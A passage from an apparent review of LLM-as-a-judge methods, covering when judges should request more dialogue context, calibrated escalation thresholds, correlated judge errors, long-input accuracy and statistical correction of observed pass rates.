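The field for missing information makes it harder for the judge to request context just to avoid a decision. The judge could write "more context needed" about any item, but a specific entry such as "which product the user asked about" gives a program or a person something to look for. The entries also show what the excerpts often lack. If the judge mostly requests the user's last question, the team should add that question to every excerpt to avoid a second round.

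The judge also needs a way to decline in the second round, because the dialogue may not contain the answer either. For example, the user may have written "Can I take two of these?" without saying what is in the bottle they are holding.

Li and colleagues tested a setup in which the second judge did not see the first verdict. They note that showing it would give the second judge more information but would also make its errors depend on the first judge's. Deciding what else to include in a second round is harder, since extra dialogue can mislead as well as inform.

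The reported results must include the number of undecided items. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave their judges a similar label, CANNOT_ASSESS, and excluded the items that received it from the accuracy figures. This convention is reasonable, but it lets a judge raise its accuracy by declining hard items.

### What escalation gains on 1,000 items

An invented example shows how much the protocol could improve accuracy. Suppose a team has 1,000 items, and 200 of them need context that the excerpt leaves out. A judge that sees only the excerpt is right on 95% of the other 800 items and 55% of the 200, which gives 760 + 110 = 870 correct verdicts, or 87.0%.

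Suppose the judge can ask for more context, and does so for 60% of the 200 items that need it and 5% of the 800 that don't. It escalates 120 + 40 = 160 items and judges 144 of them (90%) correctly in the second round. It also judges correctly 722 of the 760 ordinary items that stay in the first round, and 44 of the 80 context-dependent items that it failed to escalate. The total is 910, or 91.0%. If it asks for context on 90% of the 200 instead, the total rises to 931.

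The alternative is to show the judge the full dialogue every time, and suppose that this gives 92% accuracy. With 500 tokens in an excerpt and 8,000 in a dialogue, the four arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Correct verdicts | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt only | 87.0% | 0.5 million |
| Two rounds, judge escalates 60% of the items that need it | 91.0% | 1.78 million |
| Full dialogue for every item | 92.0% | 8 million |
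| Two rounds, judge escalates 90% of the items that need it | 93.1% | 2.26 million |

The two-round protocol uses far fewer tokens than full dialogue either way, but its accuracy depends on how reliably the judge asks for context when an item needs it. In this example, the judge has to ask on about 74% of those items to match the accuracy of full dialogue. Needless requests do little harm compared with missed ones. Sending the 40 ordinary items to the second round uses 320,000 tokens and loses about two correct verdicts.

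The 92% figure also assumes that a long dialogue makes easy items slightly harder to judge. If full dialogue gives 90% accuracy on the 200 items, as the second round does, it must give 92.5% on the other 800, where the excerpt alone gave 95%. If full dialogue were as accurate as the excerpt on those 800, it would get 760 + 180 = 940 items right, more than either version of the protocol, and the only remaining argument for two rounds would be cost.

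### A threshold with a guarantee

Chow's rule requires the chance that a verdict is wrong, which judges often estimate poorly. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to set a threshold without assuming that the judge's estimate is accurate. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and the method finds a threshold at which the accepted verdicts meet it. The method also limits the chance of missing the target, usually to 10%. It applies to judges that choose the better of two answers.

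The method starts with a better measure of confidence. GPT-4-turbo, the strongest judge in the study, was overconfident. On one set of chatbot answers, the probability it gave to its chosen label differed from its accuracy by 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues replaced that probability with a poll of simulated annotators. They gave the model five examples of one person's past choices and asked it to predict that person's next choice, then repeated this for five people. The new confidence score is the winning answer's average probability across these predictions, so it is low when the simulated people disagree. This reduced the average gap to just under 10 points.

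Most of the gain seems to come from asking the judge several times with different examples, although the method's name suggests that it comes from imitating real people's tastes. When Jung and colleagues assigned the choices in the examples at random, the gap still fell to 11 points. On a second task, comparing summaries, it fell from 20 points to 8 with random choices and to 4 with real ones.

The threshold comes from a calibration set, here about 500 items with human labels. The procedure starts with a threshold close to 1, which only the most confident verdicts pass, and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how many of the accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels. Suppose the judge accepts 100 items and is wrong on 4. The observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be higher. If it were 8.9%, the judge would still make 4 errors or fewer about 5% of the time. The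 method therefore treats 8.9%, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, as the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence. With 40 errors in 1,000 accepted items, the observed rate is the same but the bound is only about 5.2%.

The procedure tests the thresholds in a fixed order, stops at the first one where the bound exceeds the limit, and keeps the one before it. This is why trying many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee.

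If a judge isn't confident enough, the item goes to a stronger one. Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5-turbo and then GPT-4-turbo, and the system abstained if none of the three was confident enough. They set each judge's threshold using only the calibration items that the earlier judges had sent on, because those resemble the items it will receive. Each judge had to meet the same error limit. The whole cascade then meets it too, because its error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates. To keep the total chance of exceeding the limit to 10%, they allowed each judge a third of that.

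They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random calibration sets. These are the results for summaries, with a target of 90% agreement:

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, accepts verdicts with stated confidence of 90% or more | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold set from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
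| Three judges, threshold set from the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Setting the threshold from the observed error rate (third row) gave nearly the same coverage as the full method (last row) but missed the target more than half the time. On chatbot comparisons with a target of 85%, the full method covered 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of runs, and GPT-4-turbo decided only 17.5% of the covered items. The guarantee also held when the calibration and test sets came from different chatbots.

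The savings depend on how many annotators the method simulates. With five, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every item. With one, it cost about a third less than the GPT-4-turbo baseline, and coverage on the chatbot comparisons fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. All three judges are old, so the coverage figures are out of date, but the statistical argument applies to any judge.

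The items on which the cascade abstained were also harder for people. Human annotators agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those items and 90% on the rest. This is a good sign for a method that predicts preferences, but the disagreement is about taste and has little to do with missing context. Every judge in the cascade reads the same two answers. If one answer were "Yes, you can take two", the cascade would send those five words to three judges in turn without giving any of them more context.

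### Two thresholds and a second look with evidence

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) comes closer to the two-round protocol because its second round gives the judge new information. The judge gets a factual question and a proposed answer and must classify the answer as correct or incorrect. If the judge is uncertain, a program searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the same judge again.

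They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the judge's probabilities for True and False. It is zero when the judge puts everything on one label and highest when it is split evenly. Each round has its own threshold:

| First-round uncertainty | Second-round uncertainty | Output |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the first threshold | Second round not run | First verdict |
| Above the first threshold | At or below the second threshold | Second verdict |
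| Above the first threshold | Above the second threshold | Abstain |

To set the thresholds, Badshah and colleagues run both rounds on every item in a calibration set. For each pair of thresholds, they count how many verdicts the routing rule would accept and how many of those are wrong, then compute the Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate. They pick the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this bound within the chosen limit. Only the combined error rate has to meet the limit, so a stronger second round can offset a weaker first one. Jung and colleagues instead require each judge to meet the limit alone.

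The study used four small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. It drew 2,000 questions from each of four sets and split them randomly 100 times, each time using half for calibration and half for testing. The table shows coverage when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with an error limit of 20%. The last column shows coverage after correcting for the search over many pairs of thresholds.

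| Question set | First round only | Both rounds | Both rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The second round appears to help enormously, but an error limit of 20% is loose. A team labelling medical advice probably wouldn't accept one wrong verdict in five. The loose limit also explains the two perfect scores. With search results, this judge was right on 84% of TriviaQA items and 88% of PopQA items, so every second-round verdict could be accepted without exceeding the limit. At a limit of 5%, it covered 12% of TriviaQA and nothing in the other three sets.

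Part of the gain also came from asking again with a different prompt. As a control, Badshah and colleagues ran the second-round prompt with the space for search results left empty. On HotpotQA, this raised coverage from 5% to 57% without any evidence, and real search results added only another 17 points. They report 7% for the best control without retrieval, but that figure is from another control, in which the judge reviewed its own verdict. At a limit of 10%, the empty prompt did slightly better than the full method, with 9% coverage against 4%. It isn't clear why, but the second prompt may draw out more useful probabilities from this model.

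New evidence raised the judge's uncertainty on 14% to 29% of items, depending on the question set, often because the search results were only partly relevant or contradicted one another. The second threshold is meant to catch these cases. Search results change over time, so the researchers repeated the searches about three months later. Fewer than half of the pages were the same, but the error rates stayed within their limits.

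The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the labels. Here, another small model labeled answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. If that model made mistakes, the method limits how often the judge disagrees with it, rather than the true error rate.

### Why searching for thresholds weakens the guarantee

For a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, the Clopper–Pearson bound has at most a 5% chance of falling below the true error rate. But Badshah and colleagues try every pair. With 1,000 calibration items, each threshold can take up to 1,000 values, which makes up to a million pairs. They then pick the pair with the highest coverage among those that pass, which tends to favour pairs that passed by luck.

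Suppose 20 pairs all have true error rates slightly above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If these chances were independent, at least one pair would pass 64% of the time. They aren't independent, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items, so the actual chance is lower than 64% but still above the 5% that the user was promised.

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, each one has to pass at a level of 0.000005%. Even a judge that makes no errors would then need 76 accepted items instead of 14 to certify an error limit of 20%. As the last column of the table shows, coverage on NQ-Open falls from 82% to 5%, which is lower than the coverage of the first round alone without the correction.

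Badshah and colleagues present the corrected version as the theoretically valid one but use the uncorrected version for their main results, because its error rates stayed below the limit in their tests. Those rates are averages over 100 splits, and an average below the limit doesn't show how many individual splits exceeded it. Jung and colleagues report that number, so their evidence for the guarantee is stronger. The coverage one could justifiably promise for two rounds lies between the last two columns, probably nearer the uncorrected figures, as Badshah and colleagues argue.

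A team can do better than the full correction by testing a handful of pairs fixed in advance, so it divides the 5% by about ten instead of a million. Alternatively, it can choose a pair using half of its labelled items and compute the bound on the other half, where it tests only that pair.

### Reading confidence from the judge's reasoning

Both methods depend on token probabilities, which many providers don't release. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered none as of March 2026 and that OpenAI doesn't provide them while its models reason. Even when probabilities are available, they may be useless if the judge has to answer in fixed fields. When GPT-4.1-mini answered this way, at least 99.4% of its answer probabilities were above 0.999, whether the answers were right or wrong.

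VERDI estimates confidence from the judge's written reasoning instead, without another call to the model. The judge has to list each claim in the item, check it against a source document and then give an overall verdict. A program then computes three signals:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of intermediate conclusions that point the same way as the verdict.
- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side.
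- The evidence grounding score is the share of quoted passages that really appear in the source, with longer quotations counting for more.

The program adds simple features such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words. It combines all of these into one score, using weights fitted to verdicts known to be right or wrong.

Qi and colleagues measure the score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On three public sets of claims and summaries, VERDI reached 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini, while token probabilities reached 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. With a newer model, on three of the company's own rubrics for text about jobs and applicants, VERDI flagged 17% to 23% of verdicts for human review and caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

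In some of these tests, the simple features contributed more than the three signals. On the company's own data, they did slightly better alone than the full set (0.84 against 0.83), though they transferred poorly to other kinds of text. One of the worked examples shows a flaw in the alignment signal. The judge confirms two claims about a job applicant, finds that a third is invented, and correctly rejects the text. Alignment is only two thirds because at least one confirmed claim counts against the verdict, even though a single invented claim is enough to justify rejecting the text.

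A more serious limit is that reasoning can be consistent and still wrong. On one of the public sets, 59% of the errors had an alignment of 0.8 or more. A judge that took "Yes, you can take two" to be about vitamins could quote the reply accurately, reason without contradiction and get a high score. Qi and colleagues' published prompt partly addresses this by letting the judge mark a claim as NOT_FOUND when it can't check it, which amounts to a small request for context on that claim.

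### When both judges make the same mistake

Escalation works only if the second look corrects the first look's mistakes. Critics of the second view can point to growing evidence that judges often fail on the same items, which makes a second opinion less useful than it seems.

The clearest case is a jury that takes several votes from one model. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between errors in such juries, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. On a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. Predictions of jury accuracy that treated the votes as independent were off by about 8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation were off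 by less than 1. Errors were still correlated when juries mixed models from different companies.

They show how little voting helps partly by citing Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that is wrong more often than right shouldn't gain from voting. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. The measured correlations are better evidence that voting helps little.

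Different kinds of judge can share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, which only returns probabilities, with three inexpensive LLM judges that reason before they answer. They tested the judges on nine sets of items with human labels, then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets that used rating scales. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts on these items (96.0%). If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

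As a result, a cascade that started with Jev and escalated its uncertain verdicts gained almost no accuracy. It was less accurate than the best single judge on six of the nine sets, and never more than 1.5 points ahead when the researchers tested the thresholds on fresh items. With the inexpensive judges, the gain never exceeded 2.7 points in any version of the experiment, even with thresholds picked on the test items themselves. Using more expensive second judges gave similar results. The cascade did save money, matching the best LLM judge for less than half the cost on seven of the nine sets.

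Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions. If so, the judges agreed because they all lacked the same information, and a better rubric would help more than a second judge.

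Li and colleagues had more success with Jev as the first judge. They kept Jev's verdict if its confidence was at least 90% and otherwise used GPT-6, a much stronger and more expensive model. They set that threshold beforehand, using 96 labelled pairs. On 1,610 new pairs, this cascade was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The gain in accuracy came from RewardBench, where Jev was already about as accurate as GPT-6. On the harder JudgeBench pairs, the cascade sent 65% of pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. In a live test on two new sets of pairs, both were right 90.2% of the time, but the cascade sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

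The thresholds did not always carry over. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the same procedure chose a threshold of 70%, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 labelled pairs came from that benchmark. For the live test, Li and colleagues used 100 labelled pairs from each new set and a more cautious rule that allows for chance, similar to the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The two studies' results probably differ because they involve different kinds of errors. Many JudgeBench questions need a calculation or a chain of reasoning, which GPT-6 can often complete and Jev can't. Most of Rao and Callison-Burch's items call for a rating of quality, and a stronger model has no obvious way to find the rating that people gave. A stronger judge helps when the first one failed to work something out, but much less when both lack the same fact or share the same habit.

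This objection therefore counts more against adding a second judge than against adding a second round with the full dialogue. Five judges that see only "Yes, you can take two" may all treat it as advice about vitamins, and showing them the question removes the cause of that shared error. Other shared errors would remain, such as a tendency to excuse vague advice. Of these tests, the web searches in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* most resemble a round that adds dialogue, but the paper's empty-prompt result is a reason to interpret them with caution.

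A team can test whether the second round helps by running both rounds on a labelled sample and counting the errors the second round corrects and the correct verdicts it overturns. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors and was wrong on 9 items that Jev had got right. The team should also run the second-round prompt once without the added dialogue, to check that any improvement comes from the context and not from asking twice.

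## Third view: the judge should see the full dialogue from the start

The second view works only if the judge notices that something is missing. "Yes, you can take two" has an obvious gap, because it doesn't say two of what. But "Yes, you can take two of the iron tablets" looks complete, even if the user said ten messages earlier that they had already taken eight that morning. In that case, the judge has no reason to ask for more context, its confidence will probably be high, and it will label a dangerous reply SAFE.

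The third view is that the judge should get the full dialogue every time. The judge can't account for facts it isn't shown, and it often can't tell from an excerpt whether any relevant ones are missing. The full dialogue uses many more tokens, but accuracy no longer depends on the judge requesting more context when it needs it.

### Flaws that no single turn reveals

Zheng and colleagues ran into this problem with MT-Bench in 2023, because the second turn of a question often makes no sense without the first. In one question, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the chatbot to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. When the researchers put the two turns in separate prompts, GPT-4 had trouble locating the chatbot's earlier answer, and in the example they print, it reached the wrong verdict as a result. They then put both chatbots' complete conversations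 into one prompt and told GPT-4 to focus on the second question. They report that this greatly reduced the problem.

The paper gives one example and no error rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown. But GPT-4 agreed with the human experts as often on the second turn as on the first, so showing the earlier turn did no visible harm, at least in conversations this short.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, tested judges on flaws that depend on earlier turns. They generated pairs of conversations about the same document and planted one flaw in a single turn of one conversation in each pair. The seven kinds of flaw include contradicting an earlier correct statement and breaking an instruction the user gave near the start. A judge that saw only the flawed turn would usually find nothing wrong. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, name the turn with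 the flaw and identify the kind of flaw.

The 21 judges' Elo ratings ranged from 762 for gpt-oss-20b to 1959 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On this scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If the rating model holds across that whole range, the strongest judge would be right about 99% of the time on a pair that the weakest would get right 10% of the time. Weaker judges also tended to call flaws "evasion" whatever they really were. These results show that a weak judge can miss the flaw even with the full dialogue. RankJudge always shows both conversations in full, so it doesn't measure how much worse a judge would do with an excerpt.

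### How much dialogue people need

Experiments with human annotators give more direct evidence on the amount of context. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, took 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. They asked crowd workers whether one response in each was relevant to the request (yes or no) and how useful it was (on a three-point scale). Different groups of workers saw different amounts of the earlier dialogue. Three workers rated each response under each condition, and the researchers measured how well they agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

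| What workers saw of the earlier dialogue | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request, found by a simple rule | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| The user's need, as described by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Workers agreed more about relevance when they saw more of the dialogue, but they agreed more about usefulness when they saw part of it than when they saw all of it. Workers rating usefulness also saw the user's next message, which sometimes conflicted with what came before. For example, the recommender might recommend a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might then promise to watch it. Workers who had seen the whole dialogue could reasonably disagree about whether that recommendation was useful.

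With only 40 responses, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so these differences could be partly due to chance. Kappa also measures agreement, not accuracy, and the researchers had no ratings from the original users to check accuracy against.

The direction of the ratings matters more for safety work. Workers who saw no earlier dialogue rated more responses as relevant and more as useful. Siro and colleagues suggest that these workers had no evidence for marking a response down, so they gave it the benefit of the doubt. Their usefulness labels matched those given with the full dialogue only 15% of the time. Choosing at random among three labels would produce a match about a third of the time, so the added dialogue seems to have shifted the ratings systematically. If LLM judges react in the same way, excerpts will make chatbots look safer than they are, and averaging over thousands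 of items won't correct the error.

However, the best result in the table fits the third view poorly. Workers agreed most when they saw the response with a single earlier message, the user's first request, which a program found by searching for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me". This worked well partly because users in these conversations tended to want the same thing throughout. The first request could mislead the judge in a long conversation where the user moves from vitamins to a prescription drug. But the result suggests that people needed the message that settled the question, and that much of the remaining dialogue added little.

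### Context that the dialogue doesn't contain

Sometimes even the full dialogue leaves out what the judge needs. The answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the user is pregnant or has high blood pressure, and many users don't say. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2025) examined 3,580 queries from five popular benchmarks and classed 76% as open-ended and 18% as incomplete.

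To fix this, they have a language model invent the missing context as follow-up questions with answers, such as whether the user has dietary restrictions. They tested this on 1,881 queries and three pairs of chatbots, with both people and LLMs as evaluators. Adding context raised agreement between evaluators by 3 to 10 percentage points and could reverse which chatbot in a pair was preferred. In more than 2,700 written justifications, evaluators with context paid more attention to correctness and the user's needs, and less to style.

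This is good evidence that evaluators fall back on surface features when they don't know what the user needs. It is weaker evidence for showing full dialogues, because the added context was invented and came as short questions and answers. Invented context helps us compare chatbots, but it doesn't show whether a reply was safe for the person who received it. If we tell the judge to assume that the user who was told "Yes, you can take two" meant vitamins, and then to assume that they meant the prescription drug, we learn only how the reply would serve each kind of user.

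Another response is to let the judge look for the evidence itself. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge with a fixed prompt can lack evidence about the world outside the text, such as whether a coding agent changed the file it claims to have changed. It can also lack factual knowledge, such as whether a dose matches current prescribing information. An agentic judge can run code, inspect files or search for documents, and use what it finds to decide what to check next. In the example of the two tablets, if the dialogue named the drug but not its daily limit, such a judge could look the limit up.

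The argument is convincing, but the evidence that agentic judges are more accurate is mixed. You et al. compared five of them with three models without tools that were trained to reason before judging. On RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs with subtle errors, the best agentic judge scored 83.7% and the best model without tools scored 73.9%, but the other four agentic judges did worse than all three models without tools. On JudgeBench, the best agentic judge scored 66.7% and the best model without tools scored 67.7%. The judges used different underlying models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tools. The benchmarks are also a poor test of whether gathering evidence helps when evidence is missing, because they consist of fixed pairs of answers, most of which a judge can compare without finding out anything about files or users.

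Missing context can also be blamed for errors it didn't cause. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on code that developers had chosen in real work. The best judges predicted the developers' choices only 6 to 18 percentage points better than chance. The researchers suggest that developers take account of things the judge can't see, such as their team's conventions. That probably explains only part of the judges' poor results, because other human annotators, who presumably didn't know those conventions either, did better. On a sample of 30 examples for each type of task, the annotators' majority choice matched the developer's 67% to 83% of the time, at least 12 points above the best judge.

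### Which turn the verdict should cover

Suppose a chatbot says in its first reply, "Never take more than one a day", and in its third and last, "Yes, you can take two." A judge that sees the full dialogue still needs instructions on whether to grade the last reply or the whole conversation. If the rubric requires the chatbot to state the limit, the whole conversation passes because the first reply states it, but the last reply fails on its own.

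*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this choice matters. It has 718 conversations in which users disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and approved the criteria for a good response. Of these conversations, 419 have several turns, nearly always three. A panel of three LLM judges sees the whole conversation but scores only the chatbot's final reply, because the researchers reason that earlier advice doesn't help a user if the chatbot then abandons it.

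They also tried giving credit for a criterion that the chatbot met at any turn. This rule marked another 13.5% of criteria as met. Raw agreement with the clinicians fell from 91.2% to 83.2%, and kappa fell from 0.810 to 0.612. Some chatbots gained more than others, so the choice of rule can also affect their ranking.

Rein and colleagues had told the clinicians to grade the final reply, so a panel that followed a different rule was bound to agree with them less, as the researchers acknowledge. The drop therefore doesn't prove that scoring the final reply is right. One could argue for crediting earlier replies too, since a crisis number from two messages ago is still on the user's screen, but someone in acute distress may not scroll back to find it. The researchers checked a sample of conversations in which a chatbot recognised the crisis but missed a step towards getting help. In 21% of those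 with several turns, the chatbot had offered a route to human help earlier but left it out of its final reply.

The right rule probably depends on whether the criterion requires something or forbids it. Counting every turn is lenient when the chatbot has to do something, such as state a limit, because it can earn credit at any turn, but strict when the act is forbidden. If the first reply recommends a dangerous dose, a correct final reply may come too late, and a judge that scores only the final reply will miss the harm.

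Asking for a separate verdict on each turn may not avoid the problem, because such verdicts can be hard to give consistently. When clinicians labelled each turn of the DistressBench conversations separately, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.03, close to none, compared with 0.64 for the final replies in the same conversations. Because agreement on individual turns was so low, Rein and colleagues withdrew their analysis of how chatbots deteriorate over a conversation. A team that shows its judge the full dialogue should therefore state in the rubric which replies to judge and which messages are only background, and check that people can apply the rule consistently.

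### A window of three messages

Some dialogues are so long that researchers settle for showing the judge only a few earlier messages. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The researchers drew up 28 labels, such as whether a chatbot claimed to be sentient or a user expressed suicidal thoughts. They had Gemini 3 Flash label one message at a time, and showed it the three preceding messages as context.

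The judge scored each label from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted. The researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most labels, but required at least 9 for labels about harm and a few others, to avoid false alarms. They checked the results against 560 annotations of their own. The judge's agreement with the researchers (a kappa of 0.566) was not far below their agreement with one another (0.613).

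This is a respectable result for a small window, and many of the labels can be judged from one. A claim to be sentient, for example, is usually recognisable from the message itself and the exchange around it. Three preceding messages would show what the user had asked before "Yes, you can take two", but not the eight iron tablets mentioned ten messages earlier. Moore and colleagues don't report trying other window sizes, so we don't know whether ten messages would have worked better. If the human annotators judged from the same three messages, their agreement with the judge couldn't reveal what the window had left out.

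### What long inputs do to accuracy

The main practical objection to the third view is that judges may get worse as the input gets longer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested this with 243 pairs of responses, each with a long text as context. The test compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev and similar models, known as decision models. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts by length of context for six of the judges, where guessing would get 50%:

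| Judge | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 |
| Kev-4B (small decision model) | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 76.3 | 66.1 | 39.6 | 19.5 |

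At 4,000 tokens, the small Kev-4B was about as good as Claude Opus 5.5. At 16,000, it was barely better than guessing, while GPT-5.6 had lost little or no accuracy. Each figure comes from only 41 to 59 pairs and has a standard error of 5 to 8 points, so a single dip such as Opus's at 16,000 may be due to chance. The pairs also differ between lengths, and few of the contexts are likely to resemble a chat with a user. Still, the decision models' decline is too steep and consistent to dismiss. A team that uses a cheap judge because it does well on short items should also test it on dialogues as long as the ones it will judge.

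The very low figures for d1-ultra have a different cause. It can read only 32,000 tokens at a time, so it rejected most of the longest inputs, and Subramanian counted the rejections as errors. It was right on 73.8% of the items it did answer. A team that reported only that figure would leave out its longest dialogues, where chatbots may well behave differently.

Another way to handle a long record is to shorten it, but then the judge no longer sees the full dialogue. In another test, Subramanian had judges review web agents doing tasks in a browser. The judges saw at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step and 12,000 characters of the final page, with no screenshots. All of them did poorly at spotting unintended side effects. The best F1 score, which combines the share of side effects a judge found with the share of its reports that were correct, was about 35%. The test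 doesn't show whether the cuts caused the poor results, but judges can't find side effects that appear only in the removed material.

Judges have trouble with long text even when that text is what they are judging. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on documents averaging about 9,250 tokens, such as research reports and scientific surveys. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 47% to 71% on one set of research reports, but lowered it from 33% to 20% when the model had to rank surveys by their content. These were single-author documents rather than conversations, so the results provide little evidence about how judges follow a dialogue. They suggest, though, that a good rubric won't always make a judge accurate when it has too much to read.

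One compromise is to show the judge only the relevant passages. Subramanian recommends this for smaller decision models, and it would also remove some of the irrelevant material that can shift a verdict. You et al. describe judges that keep the recent steps of a long interaction and summarise the older ones. But whatever selects the passages has to recognise what matters before anyone has judged the reply. In the film conversations, a crude rule did this better than GPT-4's descriptions and summaries, though on a task that suited the rule. In the iron tablets example, a search of the dialogue for "iron" or "tablets" could easily miss a message that reads only "I've had eight already this morning".

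## Fourth view: verdicts need human labels and statistical correction

Even with a clear rubric and the full dialogue, a judge will get some verdicts wrong, and the verdicts alone aren't enough to tell how many. If it passes 90% of a chatbot's replies, the chatbot may be good or the judge may be lenient. People who hold the fourth view measure how often the judge passes bad replies and fails good ones by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust.

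Trusted labels are expensive, so a team usually has a few hundred of them and many thousands of verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that an estimate is imprecise if it uses only the labels and biased if it uses only the verdicts. The fourth view is that an estimate should combine both.

The judge can't supply the trusted labels itself, because it tends to fail where it lacks knowledge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers and mark models' responses to them. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4o then judged which of two responses was correct, using its own answer as the reference. Its agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on questions it couldn't.

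Giving the judge the experts' answers largely fixed this, and a small model with those answers could judge better than GPT-4o without them. Current models can answer more questions than GPT-4o could, but they presumably have the same trouble with the ones they still can't answer. Reference answers also improve individual verdicts, whereas the statistical methods below correct only totals. However, each finance question and answer took about an hour to write and check.

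### Correcting an observed pass rate

A judge's passes include the good outputs it accepts and the bad outputs it fails to reject:

observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − true negative rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

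The judge in the table of 100 outputs had a true positive rate of 96.4% and a true negative rate of 29.4%, so the denominator is 0.258. If the judge passes 95% of a new batch, the corrected pass rate is 0.244 / 0.258, or about 95%. If it passes 90%, the corrected rate is 0.194 / 0.258, or about 75%.

The denominator is the factor by which this judge shrinks true differences, so dividing by it magnifies both the differences in the observed rate and the sampling error almost fourfold.

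Statistical correction doesn't work for every judge. A judge shown only "Yes, you can take two" must give every copy of that reply the same label, so its two accuracy rates add up to one and the formula divides by zero. Human labels would reveal the problem, but no formula could recover the true rate from those verdicts.

### How wide the interval is

If the judge passes 900 of 1,000 new outputs, a team that took the verdicts at face value would report a 95% interval of about 88% to 92%. That interval ignores the uncertainty in the judge's two accuracy rates, which come from only 83 good outputs and 17 bad ones. Lee and colleagues include it. Without their small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate *t* is

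√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*b* + *t*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*g* ] / (TPR + TNR − 1)

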